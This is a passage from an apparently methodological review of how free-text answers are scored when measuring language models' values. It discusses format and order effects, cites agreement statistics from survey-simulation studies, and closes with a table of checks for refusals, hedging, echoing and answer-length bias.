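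They also found that the arguments for a model's less preferred values tended to be more specific, and some contained rebuttals. Qwen 2, for example, ranked respect and trust above avoiding conflict. It argued for overlooking a friend's behaviour, then explained how doing so could damage respect and trust. A scorer that treats detail as a sign of commitment would rank these values in the wrong order.

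### Turning open answers back into categories

Many studies collect free text and then sort it into a fixed set of categories, which can bring back the format effects that free text was meant to avoid. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a two-stage procedure in which a model answers an open question and a second prompt maps the answer to one of the original options.

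Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, measured how stable this procedure is. They had ten open-weight models predict how particular people would answer political surveys, using eight methods and 32 million simulated responses. In one method, the model wrote freely, and the same model then assigned its text to a survey option. The researchers repeated each method with four layouts of the options, using either the full text or letters, in the original or the reverse order. These are the average agreements (Fleiss' kappa) between layouts:

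| Method | Models with 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Choice from a fixed list | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free answer, then classification | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Having the model write a free answer first made the result only slightly more stable than having it choose from the list straight away. Model size mattered far more. The figures don't show whether the remaining disagreement arose when the model wrote the answer or when it classified it. The task also differs from measuring a model's own values, and some instability is reasonable when a short description of a person leaves their vote uncertain. But the result contradicts the idea that a free answer keeps the layout of the options from affecting the final category.

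A fixed list also leaves no place for a compromise. If a model advises the would-be restaurant owner to take six months' unpaid leave and try the idea first, a classifier that can only choose "resign" or "stay" has to misreport the advice. In *D2VBench*, a set of 10,000 Chinese dilemmas, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark for mapping free answers to one of two opposing options, which they regard as a return to multiple choice. In their own method, two judge models compare each answer with four written options and can select all that fit.

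Their scoring introduces a different format effect. Each option comes with a list of about 13 points that an answer could mention, such as risks and responsibilities, and the basic score is the percentage of these points that the answer covers. An answer that mentions four of 13 points scores 31, while a longer answer that recommends the same action but mentions nine scores 69. The score therefore partly measures thoroughness unless the answers are of similar length.

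Prompts for scoring Schwartz values often ask the rater to choose a text's main value from a list of ten. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which used language models to sort open answers from a German survey, took precautions that would also work here. It shuffled the order of the categories in every prompt, classified each answer in a fresh session and ran every query twice. Differences between two runs with different orders can come from random variation or from order effects, so a researcher who wants to separate them would also need to repeat some queries with the order unchanged.

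### Checks for a free-text study

The checks below need few extra tools, though several require the models to answer more prompts.

| Fault | Sign in the data | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Coverage differs between topics or models | Report coverage by topic, and the range of scores the refused prompts would allow |
| Hedging | Many answers without a score, or with support for both sides | Label a sample by hand as refusal, both sides, practical advice or recommendation |
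| Echoing | Scores follow the side the user prefers | Run mirrored prompts and average the two versions |
| Surplus of approval | Positive scores for almost every value | Score human texts on the same prompts with the same scorer |
| Social desirability | Caring values high and power low in every model | Use dilemmas between equally attractive options |
| Answer length | The ranking changes with the length requested | Compare two lengths with repeated samples at one length |
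| Order of categories | Labels change when the list changes order | Shuffle the list and repeat some queries unchanged |
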